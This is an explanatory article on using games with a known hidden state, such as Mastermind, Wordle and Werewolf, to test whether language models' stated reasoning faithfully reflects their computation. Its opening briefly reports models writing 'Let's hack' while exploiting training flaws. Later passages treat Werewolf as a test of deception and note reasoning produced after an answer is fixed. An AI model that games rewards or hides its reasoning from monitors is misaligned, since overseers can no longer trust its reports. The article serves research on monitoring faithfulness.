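# Using games with a known hidden state to test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful

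## What a known hidden state can and cannot verify

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a large language model writes before its final answer. A user can ask for one with an instruction such as "think step by step", and developers train reasoning models to produce long ones unprompted. When asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model will typically write that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, and that the sides add up to 30 cm. A user can also ask for an explanation after the model answers. Both kinds of text are stated reasoning, which is what a model writes about how it reaches a decision.

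It is hard to tell whether a model's account of its reasoning is accurate. Games like Mastermind and Werewolf offer one approach because they have a hidden state, such as a code, word, card or role, that the experimenter knows but at least one player cannot see. The experimenter can compare this hidden state with what a model writes and the move it makes.

The wish to rely on stated reasoning comes largely from AI safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. It cites models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training. It also gives a reason to expect the text to matter, based on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. While a Transformer computes the next token (a word or part of a word),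 information moves only upwards through a fixed stack of layers. An intermediate result can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it down and reads it in again, so a long enough calculation has to use the written text as working memory. The paper warns that this record is incomplete, since the model may do other relevant reasoning without writing it down.

Many researchers already assume that a model's chain of thought is a true account of its computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 depended on it.

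### Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They want faithfulness measured by degree because every explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. Games add a third quality, correctness, which is whether a claim is true of the game, regardless of what happened inside the model.

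An explanation can be plausible and correct without being faithful, as a simple addition problem shows. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the problem 36 + 59 and traced which internal features contributed to the output. Some of these features behave like a lookup table, including one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one. That account is plausible, and the procedure does give 95, but it is unfaithful as a report of what the network did because it omits the lookup features. Conversely, a model that took the triangle's third side to be 14, wrote 14 and then answered 31 would have given an incorrect account that might be faithful.

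Some definitions of faithfulness have included correctness. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues called an explanation faithful if it was "both procedurally correct and accurately reflects the decision process of the model". In the November 2026 version, they dropped the requirement of procedural correctness. An explanation must now identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to produce the output, but sound logic is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. They also list soundness among criteria they call jointly necessary, however, so the new definition does not fully separate faithfulness from correctness. The narrower definition is the right one for games, because games make sound logic easy to score, and under the older definition a model could get partial credit for faithfulness by playing Mastermind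 well.

### Testing through consequences

Nobody can directly observe a network's reason for an answer. Researchers who have a model's weights can record every number it computes, but any interpretation of those numbers is a hypothesis. Reading the model's explanation closely does not help either. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation.

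Researchers are left to work out what would follow if the stated reasoning were faithful, and to check whether it does. One method is to change the factor in the prompt that the chain of thought gave as decisive, and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026) treats this as a test of a model's consistency with itself. Another method is to edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Researchers also plant hints in exam questions and count how often the reasoning mentions them.

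Each of these tests rests on an assumption. The editing method, for example, assumes that if an experimenter corrupts a step and the answer stays the same, the model did not use that step. But Barez and colleagues describe models that write a wrong intermediate value, such as 16 for the triangle's third side, and a few lines later continue with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. A model that repairs errors in this way could give the same answer despite a corrupted step that it would otherwise have used. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes more generally that the available tests are proxies with different assumptions, that they may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

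Although a game does not remove this difficulty, it makes one side of the comparison reliable, because the experimenter knows what is true and what a careful player could have worked out.

### The games

Five games recur in this literature. In most of them, one player (the keeper) holds a secret, and another (the guesser) has to infer it from clues.

- **Mastermind.** The keeper sets a row of four coloured pegs, with six colours to choose from. After each guess the keeper announces how many pegs have the right colour in the right place, and how many have a right colour in the wrong place.
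- **Wordle.** The guesser has six attempts at a five-letter word. After each attempt the game marks every letter as correctly placed, present elsewhere in the word, or absent.
- **Twenty questions.** The keeper thinks of an object, and the guesser has twenty yes-or-no questions in which to identify it.
- **Clue** (Cluedo outside North America). An envelope hides one suspect, one weapon and one room, out of 324 combinations, and the players hold the remaining cards. A player suggests a combination, and the next player who holds any of the named cards must privately show one of them.
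- **Werewolf** (also called Mafia). A moderator secretly assigns roles. By night the werewolves, who know one another, choose a victim. By day all the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect; the villagers win if they remove every werewolf before the werewolves match them in number.

In a small version of Mastermind, the code is two different digits from 1 to 4, so there are twelve possible codes. The guesser tries 12 and learns that one digit is right but in the wrong place. Four codes fit this clue: 23, 24, 31 and 41. They form the consistent set, which is every value of the hidden state that the clues so far leave possible. A claim that is true of every member is an entailed claim, and the clues prove it. One example is "The code contains a 3 or a 4, but not both." "The code contains a 1" is true of only two of the four codes, so it isn't entailed even if the code is 31. If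 the keeper drew the code at random, the probability that it contains a 1 is one half, so a guesser who states this as certain has overstated the evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true.

### Where the hidden state sits

How much an experimenter can check depends on where the secret is during play.

When the model is the guesser, the program that runs the game or some other keeper outside the model holds the secret. In the twenty-questions game in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), for example, the guessing model is told only that the secret is a common English noun, and a second model, which knows the word, answers its questions. This arrangement allows the fullest set of checks. The experimenter can check whether a claim about the secret is true, whether the clues prove it, whether a probability the model states is correct, and whether the next guess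 fits what the model has just written.

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, built a chess variant around this kind of check. Each side wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, but a player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. Each turn, the model returns a move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece is. The engine logs every transfer, so Joshi can score those probabilities after the game against the piece that was actually royal. A benchmark that records only wins would miss these errors, since a model can be wrong about the royal piece and still win.

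The hidden state can also be in the model's prompt, which might say that the model is a werewolf or list the cards in its hand. If a model told that it is a werewolf tells the other players that it is a villager, the statement is false, and missing information cannot explain it. The experimenter can also check whether the model's private reasoning mentions the role and whether its votes help the werewolves. The assigned role alone does not show whether the false statement was a lie. To determine that, some studies have resorted to asking the player. Joshi notes that WOLF, a Werewolf evaluation from 2025, used speakers' own reports of their honesty as its ground truth, and rightly calls this weaker than a logged fact.

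In Werewolf, each player can see part of the hidden state, its own role, but has to infer the other players' roles. An experimenter therefore needs a separate record of what each player could have seen. The software in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) keeps such a record. For each agent, it maintains a running estimate of the other players' roles using only events visible to that agent, and it consults the true roles only after the game, for scoring. Without that separation, an experimenter could easily mark a villager down for not knowing something the discussion had never revealed.

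In the remaining arrangement, a user asks the model to think of a number, or of an object for twenty questions, and the only secret is the model's supposed choice. There may be no secret. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) observes that a model can make up each answer on the spot to fit the earlier ones, and *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) adds that standard chat interfaces discard hidden reasoning between turns. The experimenter can check only whether the answers fit one another and whether at least one number or object satisfies them all, because there is no fact that could make a single answer false.

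The problem in twenty questions is that the secret is not recorded, and it matters little who chooses it. In Joshi's chess variant, a player also chooses its own secret and may change it mid-game, but the engine logs the choice and the prompt includes it every turn. In twenty questions, a note that the model writes for itself and the user cannot see would provide the same record.

### What the game's truth leaves open

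Researchers who know the hidden state can determine what is true of the code, card or role. With the clues, they can also determine what a player could have inferred. In any test that relies on such a game, this information does not establish what the network computed.

Suppose the secret in the two-digit code game is 31. After the clue, a model writes that the code contains a 3 or a 4 but not both, that a 1 could only come second, and that it will therefore try 31. Both deductions follow from the clue, and the guess is correct. The transcript would be identical if the network had chosen 31 directly from the clue and then produced deductions to match. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this possibility as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the chain of thought, while the text still looks plausible and may even correlate with the answer. This is a realistic possibility,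 since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often continue generating reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

If the model instead writes that the code contains no 3 and guesses 41, anyone with the engine's log can prove the deduction false. But the model may have guessed 41 because it misread a clue, in which case it has reported its own mistake faithfully. Counting false deductions would penalize the model for this faithful report.

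Jacovi and Goldberg advise against evaluating faithfulness with gold labels, meaning answers that people have marked as right, because an explanation method has to account for a model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones. A Mastermind code is a gold label, so an experimenter who marks stated reasoning against the code is measuring correctness rather than faithfulness.

The code is more useful as a reference for comparing the model's own outputs. If a model writes that 31 is impossible and then plays 31, the written reasoning cannot be the whole source of the move, whether or not 31 is the code. Agreement between the reasoning and the move is much less informative. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose and explain moves in 200 endgame puzzles, deleted every explicit mention of the move, and then had a model infer the move from the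 board and the remaining text. It recovered GPT-4.1-mini's chosen move in 38 to 40 per cent of cases, but the puzzle's actual solution in only 6 to 9 per cent. Two other models recovered far fewer moves of either kind. Parfenova treats a recoverable move as a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, not as evidence about the computation behind it. Chess has no hidden state, but the same caution applies to games that do.

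Experimenters can learn more about a model's computation by other means, such as editing its reasoning mid-game or training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a game fact from the model's activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares probe outputs with models' stated beliefs about private cards, opponents' types and secret words. In these experiments, the hidden state provides the labels, and the evidence about the computation comes from the intervention or the activations.

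The working-memory argument gives one way to infer faithfulness from good play. If a game is too hard for a model to play well without writing, and the model plays it well when it writes, then some of that text must have carried information that the moves depended on. A code with four candidates left is probably too easy for this, since a capable model could pick a sensible guess without writing. A full Mastermind board after several guesses may be hard enough, and an experimenter can check by forbidding the model to write and measuring how much worse it plays. Even if it plays much worse, the test would not show which sentences the moves depended on, or whether the model left out other considerations that shaped the move.

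## Choosing the game and the model's role in it

Most published game benchmarks are designed to rank models by how well they play. Testing stated reasoning instead requires a game with clues that have definite logical content and a secret that a program can reason about.

### Guesser or keeper

The guesser's role is the better default for the model. A guesser has to make deductions, which a program can check. It also has no secret to protect and so nobody to mislead. If it writes something false about a Mastermind code, it may have misread a clue or reasoned badly.

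The keeper in twenty questions does much less inference than the guesser, so its reasoning contains fewer steps to check. The role is suited to testing other things, such as whether a model's answers stay consistent and whether it will guard a secret. An experimenter who wants the model to be the keeper should normally put the secret in the prompt, because a model asked to choose its own may not actually choose one.

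In poker, Werewolf and Joshi's chess variant, each player keeps one secret while trying to infer another. These games produce more data per match, but a false statement is harder to interpret, because the model may have misjudged the position or may benefit from misleading its opponent.

### A hidden state small enough to list

Most checks on a guesser depend on the consistent set, so a program must be able to compute it. Cunanan and Thielscher (2023), in *On Optimal Strategies for Wordle and General Guessing Games*, set out what this takes. Their guessing game has a finite set *S* of possible secrets, finite sets of guesses and responses, and an answering function *a* that both players know. For any guess *g* and secret *s*, *a*(*g*, *s*) is the response that the keeper must give. If guesses *g*₁ to *g*ₙ have brought responses *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the consistent set is

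*C* = { *s* in *S* : *a*(*g*ᵢ, *s*) = *r*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n* }.

A program finds *C* by removing from *S* every secret that would have produced a different response. To decide whether the clues prove a claim, it tests the claim on each remaining secret.

Standard Mastermind allows repeated colours, so it has 6⁴ = 1,296 codes, and a checker can test every one almost instantly. Clue has only 6 × 6 × 9 = 324 solutions, but its clues concern who holds which card, and with three players there are more than five billion ways to distribute the 21 cards. A checker for Clue therefore needs logical inference instead of a search through every possibility.

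In Wordle, whether the clues prove a claim can depend on the word list. Before 15 February 2022, the game drew its answers from 2,315 common words and accepted 12,972 words as guesses; the lists have since changed. A model that writes "only one word fits" may be right about the short list and wrong about the long one. Cunanan and Thielscher assume that the guesser knows the list of possible answers, but concede that human players may not. The clues prove a claim on either list if it holds for every fitting word on the long list, and on neither if it fails for any fitting word on the short list. Other claims depend on a list that the model may never have seen, so the experimenter should put that list, or a shorter one, in the prompt.

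Deductions can be hard to check even when the possible hidden states are few enough to list. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only its own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-player version of Werewolf with two werewolves, a seer who can investigate one player each night, a doctor who can protect one, and four villagers. There are 840 possible role assignments, or 420 for a villager who knows only its own role. A program can list all the possibilities in either game, but a raise in poker rarely makes any hand impossible, and an accusation in Werewolf does not rule out any assignment. These clues mostly shift probabilities, and the size of the shift depends on who raised or accused.

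### Clues from code or from a language model

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang et al., 2025) describes ten kinds of task built to train models to gather information. Ordinary code computes the clues in six of them, including Mastermind, Wordle and Battleship. A language model writes the clues in the other four, including twenty questions and a murder mystery, because the answers require general knowledge. The researchers found code more reliable when a rule could determine the answer. They also had to use another model or program to discard games that the environment wrongly marked as won.

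Wrong answers from the model that keeps the secret do more damage to a test of reasoning than to a leaderboard. Suppose the secret is a tomato, and that model answers no to "Is it a fruit?" A guesser that concludes "then it isn't a tomato" has reasoned well from the answer, even though it has ruled out the true secret. An experimenter who compares that conclusion with the secret will mark it as an error.

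In open-vocabulary twenty questions, even a careful keeper cannot determine the exact set of secrets consistent with the answers so far. There is no agreed list of common English nouns to draw the secrets from, and no fixed rule for answering questions about them. Whether a piano counts as furniture, or whether a person can lift a dog, depends on who is answering. An experimenter can still check whether "it must be a mammal" is true of the secret word, but not whether the answers so far have proved it.

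A fixed list with defined attributes solves both problems. The experimenter might choose 64 animals and record in a table whether each one flies, lays eggs, lives in water and so on. The guesser may ask only about attributes in the table, and code looks up the answers. The list is then *S* and the table is *a*. The prompt should include the table, or the model may reason from its own opinion of whether a chicken flies. The game then resembles the board game *Guess Who?* and loses some of the original's interest, because the guesser no longer has to invent a good question.

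### Opponents and reasons to deceive

In Mastermind, the player who keeps the code only applies a rule, so the same guess against the same code always gets the same clue. An experimenter can therefore return to any position and run it again under different conditions, for instance without letting the model write out its reasoning.

Opponents who adapt make this harder. On Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where language models play one another, poker matches run in blocks of 100 hands. Each model sees the record of all earlier hands in the block, including both players' cards, so it can learn its opponent's habits. The organizers run every shuffled sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped, which reduces the effect of luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that the situations still diverge, because the two runs build up different histories. Two models with identical cards may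 therefore have good reason to act differently.

The choice of opponent also determines whether the experimenter can calculate exact probabilities. A raise is stronger evidence of a pair of aces if the opponent rarely raises with weaker cards. If the opponent is a program with a known betting rule, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of every possible hand. If it is another language model, the experimenter has to estimate its habits from past play. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to grade difficulty. The opponent's strategy is fixed in its easy game environments and changes in its hard ones. A fixed opponent is a better starting point for testing stated reasoning.

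Organizers may choose a game because it rewards deception. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Werewolf as a safe way to test whether models can detect manipulation and how well they can deceive. The public messages in such a game are poor evidence of what a model has inferred. Game Arena's software therefore collects two texts from each player, a private one for its reasoning and a public one for its message or vote.

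The votes are strategic too. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured how precisely each model's votes identified its opponents, and got about 0.65 for every model. They attribute the uniformity to players settling on a common target during the discussion to avoid giving themselves away. A model that has correctly worked out someone's role may vote for another player to keep its cover, so a mismatch between its private reasoning and its vote doesn't by itself show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

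Mastermind leaves much less room for such excuses. A guesser may still deliberately play a code it knows to be impossible, because the response will divide the remaining codes more evenly. If so, its stated reasoning should include this.

### Familiar or invented rules

Yin and colleagues object to well-known games because models may have learned the strategy from their training data. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same weakness in their own benchmark, *MASTERMINDEVAL*. They could not establish whether the models had seen Mastermind games in training, or whether the models were deducing codes or matching patterns.

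Familiar games make stated reasoning harder to test, because a model can remember a good move and justify it afterwards. Donald Knuth's 1977 algorithm for Mastermind opens with two pegs of one colour and two of another. A model that plays this opening and explains that it divides the possible codes well may be repeating a famous recommendation. Chess has the same problem on a larger scale. The models on Game Arena all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the organizers added a version that starts from one of 20 popular openings.

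Yin and colleagues built 96 environments to avoid familiar games altogether. Each has a hidden rule, such as a cipher, a logic circuit or an opponent's strategy. In most of them, a model submits inputs for 10 or 20 turns, sees the outputs, and then has to predict the outputs for new inputs. Because the hidden state is a rule, usually nobody can list every possibility that fits the observations. One task in Tajwar and colleagues' collection avoids this problem by using the rule of an elementary cellular automaton as the hidden state. Such a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible patterns of three neighbouring cells, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 rules, and a program can list the consistent ones after every observation.

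The model may also misunderstand new rules, in which case a false deduction shows little about how it reasons from clues. A reasonable compromise is to keep the structure of Mastermind but replace the colours with unfamiliar symbols, and to start the model in the middle of a randomly generated game. This keeps the 1,296 codes and the computed clues but makes a memorized opening useless.

### How hard the game should be

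If a model can find its move without writing anything, the text it writes may not be the reasoning that produced the move. Golde and colleagues found that models can do some of this reasoning without writing. They gave each model a set of clues that left only one possible code, along with several candidate answers. The model wrote nothing, and its choice was the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability. On standard Mastermind, Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly 67 per cent of the time when the wrong answers were random codes, and 61 per cent of the time when each differed from the right code by a single peg.

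When Phi-4 had to produce the code itself, it succeeded in only 3 per cent of positions of this size. The two tasks are not directly comparable, because a model can pick the right option by luck. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version also rose as the codes grew longer, which would be odd if the models were deducing them. Golde and colleagues suggest that the models exploited statistical regularities. A test of stated reasoning should not offer a list of options, because a model could select the answer without deducing it and still write a deduction to accompany it.

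An experimenter can easily make Mastermind harder by adding pegs and colours. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 86 per cent of standard games, 60 per cent with six pegs and eight colours, and 29 per cent with seven pegs and nine colours. A current model will probably need a larger board than o3-mini did. Larger boards are feasible, since a program can still check all of the roughly 4.8 million codes in the seven-peg version one by one.

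The right board size is one where the model usually succeeds if it writes out its reasoning and usually fails if it doesn't. If the board is too hard even with written reasoning, the text will be mostly mistakes and the moves close to random, leaving little to compare.

### Benchmarks that score results

Several existing benchmarks already record most of what such a test needs, but their scores ignore it.

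*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) uses a program called the Game Master to run five dialogue games, including Wordle, which has three versions. The program tracks the state of the game, rejects invalid moves and logs every turn. In Wordle the model explains each guess, but the quality score measures only how quickly the model finds the word. In one game printed in the paper, GPT-4 was given the clue "display" and guessed "screen", explaining that a screen is a common display device and that "the word has 5 letters". The Game Master rejected the six-letter guess and asked for another. To test the stated reasoning, a researcher would have to compare each explanation with the letters of the guess and with the earlier feedback.

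Another clembench game comes closer. A model answers a travel agent's questions, and between turns the Game Master asks it what the agent already knows, such as whether the agent has heard the destination. Each of the Game Master's questions goes to a separate copy of the conversation (forking), so no answer can affect the next one. The program records what the model has told the agent and scores the answers against that record. In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues therefore had a way to check stated beliefs against a log, though they did not apply it to the guessing games.

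In their benchmark, Golde and colleagues prompt the model to analyse all earlier feedback step by step before each guess, and they keep these analyses in the conversation. The main score is the share of 100 games that the model solves within 12 guesses. A second measure counts "perfect games", in which the model's guesses reduce the consistent set to one code and its next guess is that code. The benchmark also includes a deduction task, in which the model gets one attempt at each of more than 30,000 positions that Knuth's algorithm has played until a single code remains.

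On standard Mastermind, GPT-4o solved 33 per cent of games, but only 9 per cent were perfect, and it found the code in 3 per cent of the deduction positions. It evidently won many games without recognizing the code as soon as the clues determined it. The corresponding figures for o3-mini were 86, 78 and 99 per cent.

A model can fail a perfect game for different reasons, and the result alone doesn't show which one applies. The model may have made a faulty deduction and thought that several codes were still possible, or it may have named the right code in its analysis and then played a different one. Since the analyses are in the log, a researcher could tell these cases apart by extracting each claim and testing it against the consistent set.

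Training environments record whole games as well. Tajwar and colleagues let the model write a chain of thought in the six tasks run by code, but not in the four run by a language model. Twenty questions is one of those four, so its games contain no reasoning to check. They select the games that the model won in the fewest turns as examples for it to imitate. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward only completed tasks and deliberately ignore intermediate progress. Under either scheme, a game that the model won after a false deduction still counts as a success. Checking the reasoning in Mastermind and Wordle would require adding a function that computes the set of answers still consistent with the feedback after each turn and compares it with the chain of thought.

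Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on Wordle, Hangman, Minesweeper and two other games, then tested it on Mastermind and a maze, which were not in its training. Its average success rate matched that of GPT-5.2. Researchers can therefore study a model that guesses well and whose weights they can inspect, using a game it was not trained to win.

Game Arena has the largest collection of games. Its software saves the complete state after every turn, along with the model's action and any explanation, and the organizers have published these records. In Werewolf, the log also records which players could see each event, so a researcher can reconstruct what any player knew when it spoke. Yet the rankings are based only on results, using Elo ratings in chess, winnings per 100 hands in poker, and a rating based on win rates in each role in Werewolf.

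The organizers told the poker models to justify their actions with concepts such as pot odds, the price of a call relative to what it could win, because models in pilot runs often gave no strategic justification. A mention of pot odds is therefore weak evidence that they influenced the decision. The arithmetic, however, is easy to check. In one published hand, GPT-5 mini held two tens and called a final bet of 10 into a pot of 20. It had to pay 10 for a chance to collect 30, so the call would be profitable if it won more than a quarter of the time. A researcher could check whether the model calculated that threshold correctly and whether its stated chance of winning was above it.

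The newest version is broader, but its scoring is even coarser. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games, with Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Five of the ten have hidden information, though Werewolf is not among them. The overall ranking counts each match as a win, a draw or a loss, so a match of 100 poker hands counts as a single result. Some of the new games would suit tests of stated reasoning. In Dark Hex, a player discovers an opposing stone only by trying to move onto it, so code computes every clue. In Bargaining, each player has private valuations of the items and can send messages, so a researcher can compare what a model tells its partner with what the items are worth to it.

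More detailed scoring can change the ranking. *Poker Arena* (2026) rates seven models on nine aspects of play as well as on chips won. Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of the nine ratings, while Grok came first on that average and second on chips. A model's rank on a poker leaderboard is therefore an uncertain guide to how well it plays, and an even weaker one to whether its explanations are faithful.

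The games differ in which of these checks they allow, assuming that the experimenter logs every turn:

| Game | Possible hidden states | Can a program test whether the clues prove a claim? | Can it compute exact probabilities? | Can it check what a player says about its own secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind | 1,296 codes | Yes | Yes, if the code is random | The guesser has no secret |
| Wordle | 2,315 answers on the original list | Yes, for a stated word list | Yes, if the draw from the list is random | The guesser has no secret |
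| Twenty questions, open vocabulary | No definite number | No, only whether the claim is true of the secret | No | The guesser has no secret |
| Twenty questions, fixed list and attributes | As many as the list contains | Yes | Yes, if the draw from the list is random | The guesser has no secret |
| Clue | 324 solutions, but billions of deals | Yes, with logical inference | Only with a known rule for which card a player shows | Seldom needed, as players make few claims about their cards |
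| Two-player poker | 1,225 opposing hands before the shared cards appear | Seldom useful, as bets rarely exclude a hand | Only against a known betting rule | Not in Game Arena's version, which has no messages |
| Eight-player Werewolf | 840 role assignments | Partly, from revealed roles and the seer's findings | No, as they depend on how the others talk and vote | Yes, against the assigned role |

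## Checking a guesser's stated deductions

To check a guesser's reasoning, an experimenter logs every guess and clue, runs a program that lists the secrets still consistent with the clues after each turn, and splits the model's text into claims. The experimenter then checks whether each claim is true of the secret, whether the clues prove it, and whether the model's next guess follows from it. A claim can be true without being proved, and a model may act on a false claim or ignore a proved one.

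### A worked example

This example uses the two-digit code game again, but digits can now repeat, as in standard Mastermind. There are 16 possible codes, from 11 to 44, and the secret is 23. The model guesses 12 and scores no exact matches and one misplaced digit.

The program needs an exact scoring rule, and Golde and colleagues give one that handles repeated digits. For a secret *s* and a guess *g*, the number of exact matches, *b*, is the number of positions where they have the same digit. To find the number of misplaced digits, *w*, the program compares every ordering of *g* with *s*, takes the highest number of matching positions, and subtracts *b*. For example, if the secret is 23 and the guess is 12, no positions match, so *b* is 0. Reordering the guess as 21 makes the first position match, so *w* is 1.

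The subtraction prevents double counting. The guess 22 scores one exact match and no misplaced digits against the secret 23, because the secret has only one 2. A checker that counted the other 2 as misplaced would compute the wrong set of consistent secrets and count the difference as the model's error.

Of the 16 codes, only 23, 24, 31 and 41 fit the response to 12. Suppose the model writes, "The first digit is 2." This is true, but the clue does not prove it, because 31 and 41 also fit. A checker that compared the statement only with the secret would count this lucky guess as a deduction.

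If the clues are accurate, the secret is always among the codes consistent with them, so any claim the clues entail is true of the secret. If the program finds a claim that holds for every consistent code but not for the secret, either the scoring has a bug or the log contains a wrong clue. Experimenters should look for such cases before they judge any model.

The program has to compare claims about what is possible, and lists of candidates, with the consistent set rather than with the secret. "The code could be 31" is correct after this clue, even though the code is 23. *HypoSpace* (2025), a benchmark in which models propose hypotheses that fit some observations, uses two scores that suit lists of candidates: the share of listed hypotheses that fit the evidence, and the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model lists. A model that lists only 23 and 24 would score 100 per cent on the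 first and 50 per cent on the second, because it has left out 31 and 41. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language logic benchmark, listing too few or too many cases accounted for 50 to 64 per cent of each model's errors.

A model may also make claims about the guess itself, for example that 21 "narrows it down". The program can test this by computing the response that each remaining code would give. If the remaining codes are equally likely, the expected information from a guess, in bits, is

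−Σ *p*ᵣ log₂ *p*ᵣ,

where *p*ᵣ is the share of the consistent set that would produce response *r*. The guess 21 scores one exact match against all four codes, so it yields 0 bits and the claim is false. The guess 23 gets a different response from each code and yields 2 bits, as do 24, 31 and 41. The guess 33 cannot be the code, but it yields 1 bit by separating the two codes that contain a 3 from the two that don't.

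The table applies all three checks to possible statements, each followed by a guess. A guess in the table fits if it satisfies what the model has just written.

| What the model writes | Next guess | True of 23? | Proved by the clue? | Does the guess fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The code contains a 1 or a 2, but not both." | 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The code contains a 1 or a 2, but not both." | 33 | Yes | Yes | No |
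| "The first digit is 2." | 24 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The code contains a 1." | 31 | No | No | Yes |
| "The code must be 23 or 24." | 31 | Yes | No | No |

Some models of 2024 and early 2025 struggled to deduce the code even in this small game. Golde and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved every game of this size, but when they gave it clues that left only one possible code, it named that code just 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini solved 99 per cent of the games and named the remaining code 34 per cent of the time, while o3-mini scored 100 and 99 per cent. In their larger games, GPT-4o's success rate fell almost to zero when it had to combine the responses to four guesses. Experimenters should record how many clues each claim depends on, because a model may interpret single clues well but fail to combine them.

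### Why the next guess matters for faithfulness

Suppose the secret had been 41 instead of 23. The response to 12 would have been the same, so the model would have received an identical prompt. With the same random seed, it would have written the same text, including "The first digit is 2", and made the same guess. The claim about the first digit would be false, even though nothing inside the model had changed. Checking a claim against the secret therefore cannot show whether the claim is faithful.

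Checking whether the clues prove a claim tests the model's reasoning better than checking the claim against the hidden state, because the model has seen the clues. It still does not measure faithfulness, since a model that misreads a clue can faithfully report its mistaken reasoning.

Suppose two models both write, "The code must be 23 or 24," but one then guesses 23 and the other guesses 31. Their claims are equally true and equally unproved, and only their guesses differ. The second model's claim rules out 31 as the code. Guessing 31 would show whether the code is 23 or 24, but guessing 23 would also show this and, if the claim is true, would have an even chance of being correct. Unless the second model gives another reason for guessing 31, its text does not explain the guess.

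A program can automate this comparison by listing the codes that fit everything the model has claimed, correct or not, and checking whether the guess is among them. If it isn't, the experimenter checks whether the model stated a purpose for the guess. For example, a model that plays 33 "to find out whether there is a 3" has given a reason that fits its move, though 23 would have been a better guess.

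*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also separates faithfulness from the validity of the steps, but it counts agreement between the steps and the final conclusion as part of validity. In a guessing game, this agreement should be scored separately because it bears on faithfulness. A single mismatch may have a trivial cause, such as an error in copying the code or random word sampling. Running the same position many times would show whether the mismatch is systematic.

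When the guess fits the stated deductions, an experimenter can learn more by editing the list of candidates in the text and seeing whether the guess changes. Models that state probabilities need a different comparison, because a probability seldom rules out a move.

Sometimes a guesser reaches a conclusion but doesn't act on it. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of rule-discovery games, some of the stronger models effectively reached the hidden rule but abandoned it or ran out of turns before submitting it. This could be reasonable caution if other rules still fitted the evidence, so an experimenter needs to check for such rules before calling it a contradiction.

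### Extracting claims from text

A guess is easy to read from a log, but the claims behind it may be scattered through pages of free text. Researchers usually have another language model extract them. That model can introduce errors, for instance by completing a deduction the player left unfinished. The extraction prompt in *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) guards against this by instructing the extractor to count only explicit statements, not to solve the puzzle, and not to infer one statement from another. But it also supplies the correct answers and asks only which of them appear, so it cannot collect false claims. For a guessing game, the extractor should see neither the secret nor the consistent set.

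An extractor must also distinguish assertions from suppositions. "Suppose the first digit is 1" is not a mistake, even if the first digit turns out to be something else. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues label tentative claims separately in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). They had GPT-5.2 extract claims from models' reasoning about grid puzzles, checked the claims with a program, and had GPT-5-mini identify the earlier claims that each one relied on. They inspected 200 of these reconstructed inferences by hand and found that 75.5 per cent were fully correct. The standard was strict, since a single missing premise made the whole inference wrong, but the result suggests caution about any analysis that depends on why a model drew a conclusion.

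In a guessing game, a statement about the answer can be true without following from the clues. This normally can't happen in their puzzles, because a grid puzzle normally has one solution and the solver can see all the information needed to find it. Any true statement about the solution therefore follows from the starting position. In Mastermind, this holds only once the clues leave a single possible code.

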